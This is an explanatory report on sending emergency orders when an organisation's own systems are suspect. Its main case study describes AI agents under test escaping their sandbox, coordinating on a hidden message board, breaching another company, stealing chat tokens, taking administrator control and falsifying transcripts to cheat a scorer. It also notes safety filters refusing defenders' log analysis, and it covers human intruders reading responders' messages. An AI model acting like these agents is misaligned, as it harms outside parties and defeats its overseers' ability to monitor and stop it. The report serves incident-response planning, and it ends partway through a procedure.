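# Giving emergency orders when an organisation cannot trust its own systems

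## What an emergency order needs when internal systems are suspect

An emergency order is an urgent instruction, such as "stop all runs" or "disconnect", that people must act on before they can investigate fully. Organisations usually send such orders over their everyday systems, such as email, chat and office phones. That works for a fire or a storm, but it works badly when the emergency is inside those systems, because whoever controls them may be able to read the order, alter it or send a different one. The suspect may be an outside intruder or the organisation's own software, as with the AI agents under test at OpenAI that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

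Suppose the head of security at a company with a large computing cluster sees signs that an intruder has administrator access to the company's accounts. She wants the cluster off within ten minutes, which requires forty people at three sites to take or allow some action. If she posts the order in the operations channel, she will not know who else reads it, or whether a reply of "done" comes from the engineer whose name is on it. The engineers cannot easily tell whether the order is real either, because a chat message telling them to kill every job on the cluster, from someone who has never given such an order before, looks a lot like what an intruder would write.

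### In-band and out-of-band channels

An in-band channel is a means of communication that runs on the systems under suspicion, in this case the company's email and chat. An out-of-band channel does not depend on them. A US government security control, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-37 Mappings*, gives some examples, including direct access to a machine without going through the network, a network path physically separate from the everyday one, and the postal service. The control's test is that a breach of the in-band channel should leave the out-of-band channel unharmed. *To OOB, or Not to OOB?* (Hudak, 2022), an article for the security consultancy TrustedSec, applies much the same test to an ordinary office. A company that runs on Microsoft 365 and Active Directory (Microsoft's system for storing accounts and checking passwords) cannot count Teams,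 or anything else people open with the same login, as out-of-band.

Whether a channel is out-of-band depends on which system is suspect. The head of security's personal phone is out-of-band if an intruder has broken into the email system, but in-band if the intruder is in the phone network. If she opens the company's chat app on that phone, she is using the company's systems again, even though the phone is her own.

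The organisation needs to find shared dependencies, which are components that two channels both need. One fault or intruder can therefore disable both channels. These dependencies are often mundane. The list of everyone's home numbers may be on the shared drive, and the desk phones may run over the same network as the computers. ArmorText's *Out-of-Band or Out of Luck*, a vendor's podcast and so not a neutral source, quotes FBI advice to plan for email and internet telephony both being compromised. An older edition of the incident guide from NIST, the US standards institute, recommended that organisations keep several "separate and different" means of communication in case one failed, and two chat programs behind one login would not meet that standard.

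### Reading, forging and blocking

Someone who controls a channel can read an order, forge one, or stop one from arriving.

An intruder who intercepts an emergency order can prepare for it, so the order needs to be kept secret. *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote for federal agencies, warns that some adversaries monitor the response and change their methods to escape it. CISA recommends telling the users of compromised machines by phone because an email could tip off the attacker.

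Forging an order, or spoofing, means sending a message that appears to come from someone else. Authentication guards against this by checking that an order comes from the person it names and that nobody has altered it. A familiar name in the company chat is weak evidence, because it proves little more than that the sender could post to the channel. In September 2022, as Hudak notes, an intruder at Uber announced the break-in on Slack, the company's own chat system.

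An order needs availability, meaning that it still gets through when an intruder tries to block it. Channels can also fail without an intruder, and Hudak lists vendor outages and severe storms alongside ransomware. He distinguishes unavailable channels from untrustworthy ones, which matters because people notice within minutes that chat is down, while a chat that an intruder is secretly reading looks normal. Selective blocking is even harder to notice. If an intruder deletes one message from forty inboxes, the sender still believes that forty people have their instructions.

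A channel can have any of these properties without the others. For example, a loudspeaker in the machine room reaches everyone present but offers no secrecy, and an encrypted message from a stolen account is secret even though it is forged.

### Why a stop order can often do without secrecy

For an order to stop, authentication and delivery usually matter more than secrecy. The order has to stay secret only until it is carried out, because whoever is using the cluster will notice when it loses power. If the engineers can act within a minute of hearing the order, an eavesdropper gets at most a minute's warning.

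When an order takes time to carry out, an intruder who reads it at the start can use the delay. If shutting the cluster down takes an hour, the intruder has an hour to copy data out or move to other machines. According to CISA, defenders want to find every foothold before they act, because a partial clean-up warns the adversary, but each day of looking leaves the adversary inside. It is probably sensible to keep the investigation and planning secret, then give the order openly to everyone at once. Hudak similarly advises restricting the out-of-band working channels to the people handling the incident and having at most a one-way emergency system for the rest of the staff.

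An emergency order can fail because a real one doesn't arrive or isn't believed (a missed order), or because people obey a forged or mistaken one (a false order). Stricter checks reduce false orders but produce more missed ones, so how strict to be depends on which error would do more harm. Pausing a computing job that can resume from a saved copy loses some hours of work, so an organisation might reasonably let engineers do it on weak evidence. It should require much stronger evidence before anyone obeys an order to restart, delete data or hand over passwords. Some orders to stop are also dangerous, since switching off security monitoring would help an intruder, and the wrong shutdown in a hospital could hurt people.

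### What goes into the order

People who issue public warnings have already worked through most of the problems of drafting an emergency order. *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), published by the standards body OASIS, is a standard format for emergency alerts over any kind of network. It grew out of work that more than 130 emergency managers and technologists began in 2001. OASIS designed it for floods and fires, but its fields closely match the parts of an internal order.

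| Part of the order | What the recipient or issuer needs to know | Nearest item in the alert format |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer and authority | Who is giving this order, and may they? | Sender (required), sender's name |
| Action | What should I do? | Instruction |
| Scope | Which machines, sites or people? | Area, addresses |
| Time | When did the issuer send it? | Time sent (required) |
| Expiry | How long does it hold? | Expiry time (optional) |
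| Proof | How do I know it is real? | Digital signature (optional) |
| Acknowledgement | Did they get it? | "Ack" message |
| Cancellation | How does the issuer take it back? | "Cancel" message naming the earlier one |

All of this can be short. OASIS suggests about 160 characters for an alert's headline, because some devices show nothing more, and a whole order fits in that space:

> This is a real order, number 7, sent to the head of security on 3 May at 14:10 UTC. Power off all of cluster B now. Leave cluster A on. Call for new orders at 18:00. To confirm this order, use the number on your card.

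The order includes the word "real" because organisations run drills. The alert format requires every message to carry a status that distinguishes "Actual" from "Exercise" and "Test". The number and date guard against replay, in which an intruder resends a genuine old order.

The engineers may be certain that the head of security is on the line and still not know whether she has the authority to shut down a cluster that earns the company money. The organisation has to settle this beforehand. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) advises organisations to write into policy which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment.

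If an alert has no expiry time, the OASIS standard lets each recipient decide when it has lapsed. In the example, that would leave forty engineers to decide individually when to switch the cluster back on. NIST also suggests considering how long a containment measure should last, with examples ranging from an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours to a permanent fix. However, a stop order should not lapse automatically. If machines restart at 18:00 unless a new order arrives, an intruder only has to block the new order. The text above therefore includes the instruction "call for new orders".

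Cancelling an order needs as much proof as issuing it, because the easiest message for an intruder to forge is "false alarm, carry on". The cancellation also needs careful wording. In a list of possible changes to the standard, OASIS notes that there are several ways to cancel an alert, each with a subtly different meaning. People may reasonably respond differently to "Order 7 was a mistake", which withdraws a message, than to "The danger is over", which describes the actual situation.

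### Ways to prove that an order is real

The simplest check is a callback, in which the recipient contacts the supposed sender on a number or address known beforehand. People do this when they hang up on a caller who claims to be from their bank and ring the number on the back of their card. The contact details must not come from the message, because a forger could have supplied them. The OASIS format, for example, has a field for a contact who can confirm an alert, and in a forged alert the forger would fill it in. Callbacks also scale poorly, because if forty engineers ring one head of security, most will find the line engaged. A large organisation therefore needs a staffed desk, or a few people who verify the order and pass it on.

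A code word is a secret word agreed in advance that marks a message as real. The FBI (2024) advised families to choose one to check each other's identity, in an alert that also warned of AI-cloned voices, and repeated the advice in a later alert (FBI, 2025). MPR News' *How to protect yourself from AI scams this holiday season* (2024) adds a callback, advising anyone who gets a distressed call from a relative to ask for the word, then hang up and call the relative's real number. An eavesdropper learns the word when it is spoken, so on a channel that someone may be listening to, it can be used only once. A code word also doesn't protect against honest mistakes. The false alert sent to American broadcasters in 1971 carried the correct word.

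In a challenge and response, the recipient asks a question that only the true sender can answer. A mother who doubts that the caller is her son might ask what he broke at his cousin's wedding. Personal questions are a poor choice for a company, where an intruder may have read years of email. Military radio operators use a printed table of letters instead. *Authentication Table*, a page from an army communications course, gives an example in which the challenge "Charlie, Xray" has the reply "India" and "Delta, Lima" has the reply "Kilo". An eavesdropper who hears one exchange learns only one entry in the table. However, the sender has to be there to answer. When recipients are not allowed to reply, as with an order for radio silence, operators use a one-way version. Everyone holds the same list of letter pairs, and the sender reads out the next unused pair, which nobody uses again. This version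 would suit a stop order sent to forty people at once.

A digital signature does the check by mathematics. The sender's computer uses a private key, which is a secret number, to calculate a signature for one particular message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature fits, and it will no longer fit if even one character of the message changes. Phones check updates this way and refuse any that lack the maker's valid signature. A signed order can travel over a channel that the enemy controls, because the enemy can read or block it but cannot alter it unnoticed. The recipient does need the right public key, because an intruder who can swap keys in the company directory can sign as anyone. *Out-of-band verification*, from the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, therefore suggests checking a person's key with them face to face before relying on it.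 The private key needs protecting too, because an intruder who controls the laptop it is on can sign forged orders that pass the check.

Under the OASIS rule for public alerts, software must not reject an alert merely because it cannot verify the signature. It must still process the alert, and it should tell the user that the check failed. Putting delivery ahead of verification is reasonable for a tornado warning and may also be right for an order such as "power off cluster B". It would be disastrous for a request such as "send me the administrator passwords".

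Requiring two people to agree protects against one person who is dishonest, deceived or under threat, which is why a business may require two signatures on a large cheque. It doesn't establish that either approval is genuine, so each still needs its own check. It also adds delay, and a real order will be missed if the second person is asleep and has no deputy. An organisation could let one person stop the cluster and require two to start it again.

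### One login behind everything

Most of these checks fail together if they rest on the same identity system. Under single sign-on, staff log in once to open everything. A central service checks the password and issues an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder use an account or service without a password. This is convenient and, on ordinary days, often safer than dozens of separate passwords. But an intruder with full control of that service can issue tokens in anyone's name, and so can read the head of security's mail, post as her in the operations channel and lock her out of both. In many companies the same login also opens video calls and the phone system. In some, the door badges depend on it too, so an engineer carrying a printed order may not be able to enter the machine room.

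The methods people use to verify an order may also depend on the suspect systems. If engineers look up the callback number in the company directory, the intruder may have supplied it. A code word kept in a password manager that opens with the company login is no longer secret, and two approvals in one internal tool may come from one person with two tokens. Everything people will use to check an order has to be stored outside these systems before an incident, on a printed card or on a device with a separate account. Hudak suggests setting up tablets in advance to connect to the emergency system, and testing at least once a year that everyone can get on.

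NIST gives redeploying the primary authentication platform as an example of a procedure to keep ready for emergencies. Someone has to order that work to begin, and the order has to reach people who cannot trust their own logins at that moment.

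## AI agents with access to company messaging, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. There they obtained working credentials for the company's staff chat platform. A week later, agents took administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research systems while OpenAI staff were still investigating an alert about the agents.

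An agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next step without a person approving each one. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must build a working attack on software with a known weakness. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company ran the test with some safeguards switched off to find the limit of what the models could do. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

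### Orders between the agents

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). But the agents shared one service, an internal store of software packages called Artifactory, and they began leaving notes for each other in it. In the first note, on 12 May, an agent asked whether anyone had a file that was missing from a task. OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July after agents had taken control of it. By the afternoon of 8 July, the agents had found another way to leave notes.

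This second message board grew quickly. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigators found that the agents on the board mostly had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and were looking for a way to cheat. This is consistent with OpenAI's figures, which show that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

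Agents used the board to give orders as well as share information. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Nobody at OpenAI had given this agent any authority, yet others took on its assignments and passed parts of them on. Agents also adopted words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid disrupting each other's work. Once the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% of the agents then active on the board quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

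Because of the board, ending one run did not remove what that run had found. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. A stop order therefore had to cover the board and its contents as well as the running agents. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

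### Hugging Face's chat credentials

The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to OpenAI's timeline. At 21:06 they confirmed that they had a valid user token for the company's messaging platform, and by 16:28 the next day they had every type of token the platform uses. That evening they joined an outside machine to Hugging Face's VPN, the private network that lets staff reach internal systems from elsewhere. They registered devices on that network 181 times, according to *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's summary of Hugging Face's technical account.

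An access token's permissions determine what its holder can do. With enough permissions, an agent could have read the discussion of its intrusion or posted in it under an employee's name. OpenAI does not say which permissions the tokens the agents took had.

It is also unclear what the agents did with the tokens. OpenAI reports that agents "validated" them, which means only that the platform accepted them. Elsewhere it lists the messaging platform among the Hugging Face services that the research model "accessed", which suggests more than validation. It does not report that any agent read a conversation or posted a message. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentions the theft of "several credentials" but does not mention chat. Neither company describes in these documents how its responders talked to each other.

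The agents' goal makes it less likely that they were monitoring the security team's response. Hugging Face interprets the entire intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test, in a passage from its timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues largely agree, though they think the agents were looking more for clues to how the automated scorer worked than for the answers themselves. For either purpose, a company's chat is mainly useful as another place to look for passwords and files. The agents had little reason to care what the security team was planning unless the plan interfered with their search.

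MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes an intruder that changed routes and rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed a path. Someone reading the defenders' messages might behave this way, but the article also gives a simpler explanation. The agents' temporary environments kept disappearing, so they had to keep rebuilding their tools whatever the defenders did.

Hugging Face's responders could not have known this at the time. From Saturday evening until someone revoked the tokens, the company's chat was an in-band channel, as it is when human intruders read responders' messages. Hugging Face had revoked the affected credentials by 16 July but has not given the hour. The VPN access would also have cast doubt on callback numbers in a company that keeps them on its internal network.

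Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring connected several weak signals and detected a wider attack, but it did not mark the alert as critical, so it did not page the on-call team immediately. The company said it lost valuable response time as a result, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The channel to the responders seems to have been working, but nothing was sent over it. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

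The responders then wanted AI models to help read a log of more than 17,000 actions, but the commercial models they tried first refused, because the providers' safety filters could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone carrying one out. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face points out that this also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company, and it now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

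### Administrator control at OpenAI

Agents reached systems that responders depend on, though OpenAI does not report that they reached its staff's email or chat. At 14:43 UTC on 19 July, under three hours after the first alert, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stores passwords and keys. These included credentials for sensors belonging to the company's security monitoring tool, which had raised the alert. Agents also obtained tokens for the service that controls permissions in OpenAI's cloud, and gained full administrator rights over a cluster in the research environment.

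OpenAI's account contains no sign that agents used the monitoring credentials to silence an alarm. If they had, the responders might have taken the silence as good news.

An out-of-band order can still fail if agents have administrator rights. Suppose the head of security phones an engineer on a clean line, proves who she is and tells him to stop all runs. He will normally do this by typing a command into the cluster's control software. Agents with administrator rights over that software may be able to undo the command or start new runs, even though nobody has tampered with the call. Someone who can cut the power or unplug the network avoids this problem.

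OpenAI does not report that any agent resisted a shutdown in this way, but its responders had to do much more than stop the test. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created and shut down six sets of processes agents had started. They also began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster.

### Eight days, then five and a half hours

OpenAI's longest delay after an alert came from a decision not to stop an agent run. On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to scanning activity inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. No stop order went out, so a faster or safer channel for sending one would not have shortened the delay.

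Agents had already taken administrator control of the store the evening before, though OpenAI does not make clear whether the on-call staff knew this. The agents continued for another week, then overloaded the store late on 4 July, and it stopped working. The outage led to the internal investigation that uncovered the compromise, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. Staff took the store offline on 5 July, eight days after the first alert.

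The June advice is more understandable than it seems in retrospect, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking. An on-call engineer who stopped every such run would stop many legitimate ones. But the responders had also seen agents communicating when they were meant to be isolated, which was not part of the test, and a pause would have caused little disruption. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

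Information also failed to travel upwards. An internal team had noticed agents using a message board around 26 May, and the on-call responders saw one again on 27 June. Yet in early July, according to OpenAI, the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Perhaps nobody told them, or they were told but did not see why it mattered. In either case, the people best placed to order a longer stop did not see the main reason for one. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the new message board appeared the next day.

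The next alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In that time, agents read the stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created another administrator account. One agent also solved its assigned task three minutes before the stops began.

OpenAI has not published when anyone decided to stop the runs, so it is not known exactly how much of those five and a half hours went on making the decision and how much on transmitting it. Staff probably spent much of the time investigating. The alert concerned unusual account activity, and they only later connected it to ExploitGym, so at first they did not know what to stop. The alert also came just after five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, so the time it took to reach people may account for some of the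 delay. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 19 July, that would have meant pausing at about 12:33 if someone had responded at once.

OpenAI took more than a week to shut everything down. It had blocked new ExploitGym launches by 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the research model's family. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July staff found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

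| Interval at OpenAI | Length | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Alert on 27 June to taking the package store offline on 5 July | 8 days | Staff advised against stopping |
| New message board on 8 July to alert on 19 July | Nearly 11 days | OpenAI had not detected the activity |
| Alert on 19 July to first stops | 5 h 34 min | Investigating, deciding and possibly reaching people |
| Agents' new administrator account on 19 July to its deletion | 8 h 7 min | Finding and removing it |
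| "All shut down" on 23 July to shutdown of the last checkpoint on 29 July | 6 days | Finding a model that staff had missed |

The final delay occurred because people could shut down only the copies of the model they knew about, even though the order to shut down every copy was clear. Those who reported on 23 July that they had finished were presumably honest, but they were wrong. An acknowledgement shows only that someone believes the order is complete, so the issuer also needs a list of running copies that does not depend on the memory of the people shutting them down.

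OpenAI does not attribute any of these delays to an intruder blocking or altering an order, or to staff refusing to believe one. A better emergency channel might have saved part of the time on 19 July, but not the eight days in June and July when nobody gave the order. This account of the response comes from OpenAI alone, because Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to cover the company's investigation or the compromise of its infrastructure.

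### How the two companies found the link

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The company described an autonomous system that seemed to be built on security-research software and worked from many short-lived sandboxes. With hindsight, this description fits OpenAI's test well. But other organisations run similar tests, and a criminal group could have used the same kind of software.

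OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, but OpenAI's later report gives 17 July. Neither account suggests that the two companies discussed whether OpenAI might be the source of the breach.

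On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored in an account at another company. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because an intruder had stolen them. It added that its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. OpenAI then told Hugging Face that the two incidents were probably the same.

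The two companies were convinced because each held details the other could check. The bare claim "we think our AI attacked you" would have been hard to assess, especially for a company that had just lost its chat credentials and might expect a hoax. The credentials, the server name and the storage account were much harder to fake together. The exchange resembled a challenge and response, although nobody had planned it that way.

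Exchanging the same details earlier might have helped OpenAI more than Hugging Face. The attack on Hugging Face had ended by 13 July, but agents were still running at OpenAI, and they compromised its systems most seriously on 19 July. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the name of the package server. If Hugging Face had noticed it by 17 July, a question about unfamiliar server names could have led OpenAI to stop the tests two days before that compromise.

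### Records that the agents falsified

Responders who cannot trust what people tell them over chat may turn to the logs, but at OpenAI some agents had tried to falsify those too. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts, each of which records one agent's commands, results and reasoning. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had succeeded in falsifying parts of the record, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that had run. All the falsifications they saw were small. At least 20% of the agents in their data expressed clear interest in tampering with transcripts, but by 13 July the agents had not found a way to change entries that were already written.

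The agents' reasoning shows why they did this. Many had found a way to produce the answer to their task without doing it, and expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not built such a check, so the agents were falsifying records to deceive a scorer that would not have checked their transcripts. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI also found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

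The two accounts are harder to reconcile on whether the tampering worked. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a separate record that the agents could not alter, but OpenAI does not explain this. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

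There are also reasons to treat the 7% as a rough figure. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what the investigators published, although Wijk and colleagues state that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

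Even a small rate matters for an emergency order. If the issuer asks whether a cluster has stopped and the answer comes from a log that an agent can write to, it is no more reliable than a "done" in a compromised chat. The July agents' motive is only limited reassurance, since a method of falsifying a record for a scorer may also work on a person who reads it. A safer check would use something outside the agent's reach, such as the power the machines are drawing or the traffic at a separate network switch.

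### Forged credentials and forged orders

In OpenAI's account, the agents impersonated other users many times, but only to computers. They logged in with the credentials of real Hugging Face users, forged administrator tokens that OpenAI's package store accepted, and created accounts for themselves. None of this required them to persuade anyone, since a server that receives a valid token does not check whether the request is out of character for the user.

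The agents came closest to addressing staff on 13 July, when they used a stolen key to open a draft code change in one of Hugging Face's private repositories. Programmers use draft changes to ask colleagues to review their work, but according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the agents were apparently trying to get the company's automated build system to run the code and reveal more credentials. Execution controls blocked the attempt, and the change never reached a product.

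Neither OpenAI's report nor Hugging Face's July disclosure describes an agent writing to an employee in a manager's name, or telling responders that an alarm was false. To do that well, an agent would need a valid token and would also have to know who gives orders in an emergency, how that person writes and what the team already believes about the incident. A company's chat history contains most of this information. If the tokens taken on 11 and 12 July allowed reading and posting, the agents had the material to write a convincing false order and could have sent it from a real employee's account.

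## Intruders who read the defenders' messages

Human intruders have repeatedly read or listened in on staff conversations. Russian spies took email from Microsoft's security and legal staff in the winter of 2023 to 2024. Two criminal groups, Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider, have joined calls where their victims were discussing how to remove them. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has reported that the agents of July 2026 read staff conversations.

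### Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. In late November 2023 the group began trying common passwords on a small number of Microsoft accounts, making too few attempts to lock them. One password worked on an old test account that required no second proof of identity. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), the group then found an old test application with high-level access to the company's corporate systems. It created new applications and used the old one to give them permission to open mailboxes.

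An application with this permission doesn't need any employee's password, so an executive who changed hers would not have kept the group out of her mail.

Microsoft (2024) detected the intrusion on 12 January, six or seven weeks after it began, and disclosed it a week later. The group, Midnight Blizzard, had opened only a very small percentage of the company's mailboxes, but they included those of senior leaders and of staff in cybersecurity and legal roles. At first it was looking for information about itself. Microsoft has not said what the group found. Microsoft's investigators recognised the intrusion in their mail logs partly because they knew the group's habits so well, so learning which habits they knew would have helped the group decide what to change.

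The stolen mail also contained passwords and keys, some of which customers had emailed to Microsoft. By March, Microsoft (2024) had evidence that the group was using information from the mail to get into other systems, and that it had reached some internal systems and source code. In January the company had seen no sign of access to source code. The group also did up to ten times as much password guessing in February as in January. Microsoft does not explain the increase, but a group that knows it has been discovered has less reason to hide.

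None of these three posts describes where Microsoft's staff talked to each other after 12 January. The group gave its applications access to mailboxes, and Microsoft does not report that anyone read its chat, so chat may have remained safe. The responders could hardly have been sure of that on the first day. They also had to assume that the group had whatever was in the mailboxes. In many companies, the mail of senior leaders, lawyers and security staff includes the emergency plan and the list of home phone numbers.

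### Lapsus$ on the crisis call

Lapsus$ was much less disciplined. It had eight to ten known members in April 2022, mostly in Britain and Brazil, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board, a US panel of government and private experts that studied major cyber incidents, found that some of the attackers were teenagers. They bought stolen passwords, paid employees for access and sent people login prompts until someone approved one. Microsoft (2022) also observed the group phoning help desks to have a password reset. The caller sounded like a native English speaker and could answer questions such as "mother's maiden name".

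Once inside, the group searched Teams, Slack and shared documents for more powerful credentials. When it gained full control of a victim's cloud systems, it set a mail rule that sent all the organisation's incoming and outgoing email to an account it had created. It then removed every other top-level administrator, so nobody at the organisation could switch the rule off. An emergency order sent by email would then have gone to the group.

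Microsoft also saw the group delete victims' systems to trigger their crisis response, and then join the crisis calls and chat channels. There the intruders could learn how much the victim's staff knew, what they planned to do and how frightened they were. They could also use the calls to make extortion demands. Before attacking, the group had collected information on how its targets respond to a crisis.

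Some attackers also used the victim's own chat to give false orders. The Cyber Safety Review Board learned of a few cases in which an intruder posed as help-desk staff in direct messages and urged employees to approve login prompts. The Board studied several groups with similar methods, so Lapsus$ itself may not have sent these messages.

There is less evidence about how victims moved their discussions. The Board reports that "highly effective organizations" used out-of-band communications to coordinate without the attackers listening, but its summary does not name the organisations or their channels. These organisations probably had better defences in other respects, so it is hard to say how much the separate channel helped. Some known victims also declined to take part in the review, and an organisation that had held its crisis meetings while the intruder listened would have had an obvious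 reason to do so.

After these attacks, Microsoft recommended watching response calls for people who should not be there and checking everyone who attends by sight or by voice. It also told organisations to prepare an out-of-band plan that works for several days, and to keep the plan where few people can reach it. Several days may be too short, since Midnight Blizzard was still attacking Microsoft in March, about two months after the company detected it.

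### Scattered Spider and the invented colleague

Scattered Spider is a criminal group that steals data from large companies and demands payment, sometimes encrypting their systems as well. It often gets in through the help desk, as Lapsus$ did, but takes longer to do so. FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory updated in July 2025 with partners in three other countries, describes a process of several calls. In the first calls, the group finds out what the help desk requires for a password reset. It then collects those details about one employee. Finally, it calls the help desk posing as that employee to get the password reset and the second login step moved to a phone the group controls.

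With single sign-on, that one account may open the company's email and chat. The group often searches Slack, Teams and Exchange (Microsoft's email system) for messages about its intrusion and any response to it. It also frequently joins the calls where the victim's staff are trying to remove it. The agencies think it probably does this to learn how the security team is hunting it and to prepare new ways in before the team closes the old ones. They don't say how many victims this happened to or give an example of a plan that failed because the group heard it.

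The 2025 update adds that the group sometimes creates new identities inside the victim's systems and supports them with fake social media profiles. Many people who see an unfamiliar name on a large call would look it up in the company directory, and might then find a matching professional profile online. The intruder could have made both the directory entry and the profile, so the only useful check is whether anyone on the call has worked with this person.

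Changing passwords may not remove the group either. It has registered its own devices for the second login step. It has also connected its own login service to a victim's single sign-on system, which let it sign in to any account whatever the password. The agencies have not seen it do this recently.

### What the official advice leaves open

The advisory's recommendations are mostly about keeping the group out. They include logins that a caller cannot trick someone into giving away, limits on remote-access software, and offline backups. The FBI and CISA warn that the intruders join response calls, but they do not recommend holding those calls on a separate channel or checking who is on them.

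CISA's 2021 playbooks for federal agencies cover more of the problem. They follow the stages of the older NIST guide, which NIST revised in 2025. Under the playbooks, agencies should set up out-of-band communications before an incident, along with ordinary chat rooms and phone bridges, and test their alert and communication arrangements every three months. They should run the security team's systems separately from the rest of the network, and responders should work from specially secured computers. Responders should not upload the intruder's software to a public analysis service, because the intruder could search the service for its own files and learn that it had been detected.

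In these instructions, CISA lets each agency choose its out-of-band method. It doesn't specify who may order the move, how to invite people or how to check who has joined. An agency could buy a separate chat service, formally meet the requirement and still let the intruder in when it sends the first invitation.

CISA's advice to phone the users of compromised machines also needs to include a way to verify the call, because Scattered Spider's callers pose as IT staff too. An employee who hears "this is IT security, your computer has a problem" cannot tell from the words alone whether the call is genuine. Calling back can confirm this if the number reaches a desk that knows about the incident. An ordinary help desk that hasn't been told might mistakenly say that nothing is going on.

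### Why the move is dangerous

Hudak recommends moving to the out-of-band channel automatically when an incident reaches a high severity level, or when there are signs that someone has compromised the usual channels. His rule does not require proof that anyone is reading the messages. This seems right, because defenders could easily spend days looking for proof while still sharing their plans with the intruder.

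Moving to a backup channel can itself warn the intruder. If six people who usually post all day in the security channel stop at 14:00, anyone watching will notice, and a message such as "let's take this offline" makes the move obvious. The intruder may then delete data, start encrypting machines or go quiet and wait. If the team practises the move every month, the intruder has less reason to think that today's move is real.

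The invitation is a worse risk because it may let the intruder into the new channel. If the head of security posts a meeting link in the old channel, an intruder reading that channel gets the link too. Sending a password in a separate email does not help if the intruder can also read email. Inviting only trusted colleagues is not safe either, because the intruder may be logged in as one of them.

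A team can make the same mistake more slowly by registering accounts on a new chat service with work email addresses. Anyone who can read that email can request a password reset, open the message and log in as a member of the team. ArmorText, which sells such a service, says in its podcast that organisations need a way to add people without using their main email. An intruder who has remote-control software on an engineer's laptop, as Scattered Spider often does, can also see any new channel the engineer opens there.

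Teams that leave these details until the incident may lose the replacement too. After a ransomware attack in 2019, the city of Baltimore told employees to open Gmail accounts so they could keep working. Google's security systems detected many new accounts coming from one place, and Google locked or deleted them, as Hudak recounts.

### A switch in eight steps

The head of security in the earlier example suspects that an intruder is reading the company's email and chat. She has a printed card with her colleagues' phone numbers, and the core team has tablets with accounts on a separate service. None of the official guidance sets out a full procedure, but the advice and the three cases suggest one:

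1. She decides to move, consulting her deputy in person or by phone. Neither of them writes anything about it on the company's systems. The organisation has agreed in advance that either of them can make this decision alone.

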